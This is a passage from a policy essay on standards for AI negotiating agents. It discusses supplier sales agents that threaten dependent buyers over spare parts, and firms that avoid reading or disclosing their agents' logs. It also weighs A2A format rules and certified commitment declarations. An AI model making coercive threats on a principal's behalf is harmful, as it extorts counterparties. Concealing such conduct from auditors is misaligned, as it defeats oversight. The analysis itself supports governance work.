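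A company may also prefer not to know about its own risks. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm has a 10% chance of finding a change that would save it $1 million, so looking for one is worth $100,000 on average. If there is also a 10% chance of finding a problem that the regulator would make it fix for $2 million, looking costs the firm $100,000 on average, plus the expense of the search. A supplier that has to stop every profitable threat it discovers has the same reason not to read its agent's logs. If it reads them anyway, it has a reason to omit from its plan any threats that an auditor wouldn't find.

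Requiring firms only to plan can work when the planning uncovers something that also benefits them. Massachusetts makes factories plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't make them carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of factories had carried out at least some of the projects they identified, perhaps because using less of a chemical often saves money. This approach is much less suited to preventing threats, because the supplier gains from a successful threat at the manufacturer's expense. A careful study of when buyers give in could even help the supplier make more effective threats.

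Outside auditors can check a company's plans, but the company often chooses and pays them, so they have some reason to be lenient. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that management-based strategies can help but are unlikely to produce results reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection. The main loss for the manufacturer is that it can't tell from a certificate for good procedures whether the supplier decided to allow threats.

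Meat regulators combined the approaches by also setting limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. A bargaining standard could likewise require a supplier to manage the risk of threats, and it could set targets for whatever an auditor can count, such as the share of offers the supplier honored, the share of deliveries that arrived on time, and the number of threats in a random sample of signed logs.

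### Extending the format bodies' remit

The Agentic AI Foundation or a similar body could write a conduct standard. The people who build the agents already take part in the foundation, and one of its groups covers negotiation. A rule in the official A2A libraries would also reach many developers who would never look for a separate code of conduct. The IETF's record on congestion control shows that a voluntary technical body can write a rule of conduct that most of the internet follows.

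The precedent is weaker than it looks, because suppliers have much more to gain from breaking a rule against threats. The foundation could publish a ban on threats, but the suppliers most tempted to make them could ignore it.

The committee's membership also makes it a poor body to decide whether a buyer may count on its spare parts, because the decision affects the foundry and the pump manufacturer, which probably have no seat. Giving eight seats to the largest contributors may be sensible for deciding which software projects to adopt. The foundation could add seats for buyers and sellers, or open its decisions to anyone, as the IETF does. Competition law would still limit what rivals may agree about how their agents bargain, and calling the agreement ethical doesn't necessarily make it legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ethical ban on competitive bidding.

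Arguments about conduct could also delay updates to the message format. If A2A put rules about retaliation in its core specification, a dispute like the one over the meaning of "tracking" might hold up a release that fixed a security flaw. Its developers could avoid this by keeping conduct rules in a separate document with its own schedule, but then the same committee would have less reason to write them.

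The case for a wider remit is strongest for rules closely tied to the format, such as those that require honest entries in the capability fields or define what a company commits to when it accepts an offer. A2A's developers understand both subjects well enough to write these rules.

### A field that names a commitment

A protocol could also carry the name of a commitment without defining it. The format body would specify one optional field, and others would write, test and enforce whatever the field refers to. A developer could add such a field to A2A as an extension. On the pump order, it might work like this:

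1. A trade body in which foundries and their customers both vote publishes *No spare-parts threats, version 2* at a fixed web address. The text defines a breach and names an arbiter.
2. A laboratory runs 3,000 negotiations with the sales agent. A certifier then signs a statement that gives the results, the agent's fingerprint and an expiry date.
3. The supplier adds the text's address and the certificate to its Agent Card, along with its own legal name and the name of a marketplace that holds its deposit of $21,300.
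4. The purchasing agent checks the signature, asks the certifier whether the certificate is still valid, and compares the fingerprint with the one from the supplier's hardware.
5. The purchasing agent decides what the declaration is worth. If an undeclared supplier has a 5% chance of extracting another $20,000 with a threat, the manufacturer should be willing to pay a declared one up to about $1,000 more, or $1 a housing.

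The format body only has to decide what the field looks like, and it can do that without siding with buyers or sellers. A program can check the address and signature within seconds.

Some suppliers may not want to give up threatening buyers who make threats. The field could allow a conditional commitment, which applies only to counterparts that declare the same text. The condition should depend on what the counterpart has declared, because each agent can read that. If each side promised to comply only if the other was bound, neither could tell whether its promise applied without first working out whether the other's did.

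Now suppose the supplier's declaration turns out to be false. Who answers for it depends on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | How it comes to light | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate is forged | The signature check fails before talks begin | The supplier, which loses the order |
| The supplier certified one agent and runs another | The fingerprints differ | The supplier, which also loses its certificate |
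| The vendor changed the model without telling the supplier | The fingerprints differ | The supplier, which may have a claim against the vendor |
| The certified agent makes a threat | The manufacturer produces the signed messages | The supplier, and the certifier too if its tests were careless |
| A sales manager makes the threat by telephone | Someone recorded the call, or a witness comes forward | The supplier, if the text covers the company as well as its agent |

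The declaration has to be a promise by the supplier because a certified agent may still make a threat. The certificate only supports a threat rate below about 0.1%, so a single threat doesn't prove it wrong, and the manufacturer would have no grounds for complaint if the declaration only described the test results. But if the supplier promises to make no such threats, one threat breaks that promise, and the marketplace can keep the deposit.

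The promise also gives the manufacturer a legal argument it might otherwise lack. Without a contract for spare parts, the supplier may be free to stop selling them, and a court might treat a threat to stop as hard bargaining. Breaking a published promise, or lying about a certificate, is easier to challenge. The US Federal Trade Commission has taken action against dozens of companies that falsely claimed to take part in privacy programs, even though joining was voluntary.

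How responsibility is divided between the supplier and the companies behind its agent is less settled. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as an area to clarify in future work. (The US government now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) The manufacturer shouldn't have to wait for that to be settled. It dealt with the supplier, so the text should make the supplier answer to the manufacturer first and then let the supplier recover its losses from the vendor.

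Dividing the work could produce too many commitments. If a dozen trade bodies publish rules on threats, a supplier can pick the weakest rules and the most lenient certifier, and the purchasing agent may not know what "no undue pressure, version 3" permits. Buyers could list the rules and certifiers they accept, but small buyers would probably copy the list of a large marketplace or retailer. That company would then be choosing the rules for them, even if the trade bodies had voted for different ones.

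Another risk is that nobody does the work the field depends on, which is partly why Do Not Track failed. But Do Not Track relied on the recipients of its header to restrain themselves, whereas a declared commitment restrains the company that sends it. The supplier can therefore start on its own, and it has a reason to do so if buyers will pay an extra dollar per housing. If they won't, the field will probably remain empty.

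### Setting no conduct standard

Having no standard for bargaining conduct may be better. Well-designed auctions and enforced contracts already remove many reasons to lie or cheat, and their designers don't have to define what counts as a threat. Extortion, fraud and breach of contract are already against the law. Liability also lets each company choose its own precautions, so a supplier with a simple ordering system doesn't have to pay for 3,000 test negotiations.

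A standard could do harm too. It might rule out surrogate goals or favor vendors that can afford certification, and an official list of forbidden acts might encourage companies to treat everything else as permitted.

These are good reasons to use an auction or a mediator wherever somebody can run one. But two companies that deal directly would have to rely on the courts, which are expensive. If the manufacturer had a 60% chance of recovering its $20,000 but had to spend an unrecoverable $15,000 on lawyers, suing would lose it $3,000 on average, so it would do better to pay and keep quiet. The supplier's agent could then make the same demand of every dependent buyer. Coglianese and Lazer note that liability alone sometimes gives firms too little incentive to act in society's interest, especially with problems such as pollution. The incentive is also too weak when each loss is too small to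 sue over.

Companies can protect themselves by contract, but only against threats they foresee. When the manufacturer bought its machines, it could have asked for ten years of spare parts at a fixed price, and the supplier would then have had nothing to threaten it with. Such a clause is cheap and doesn't need a committee. But a company whose agents buy from hundreds of suppliers won't foresee every threat.

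A declared commitment can fill some of those gaps, since it is a contract term somebody else has already drafted. A court might still have to decide whether a commitment in an Agent Card was part of the contract. The purchasing agent could largely avoid that dispute by citing the commitment's address and version number when it accepts the offer.
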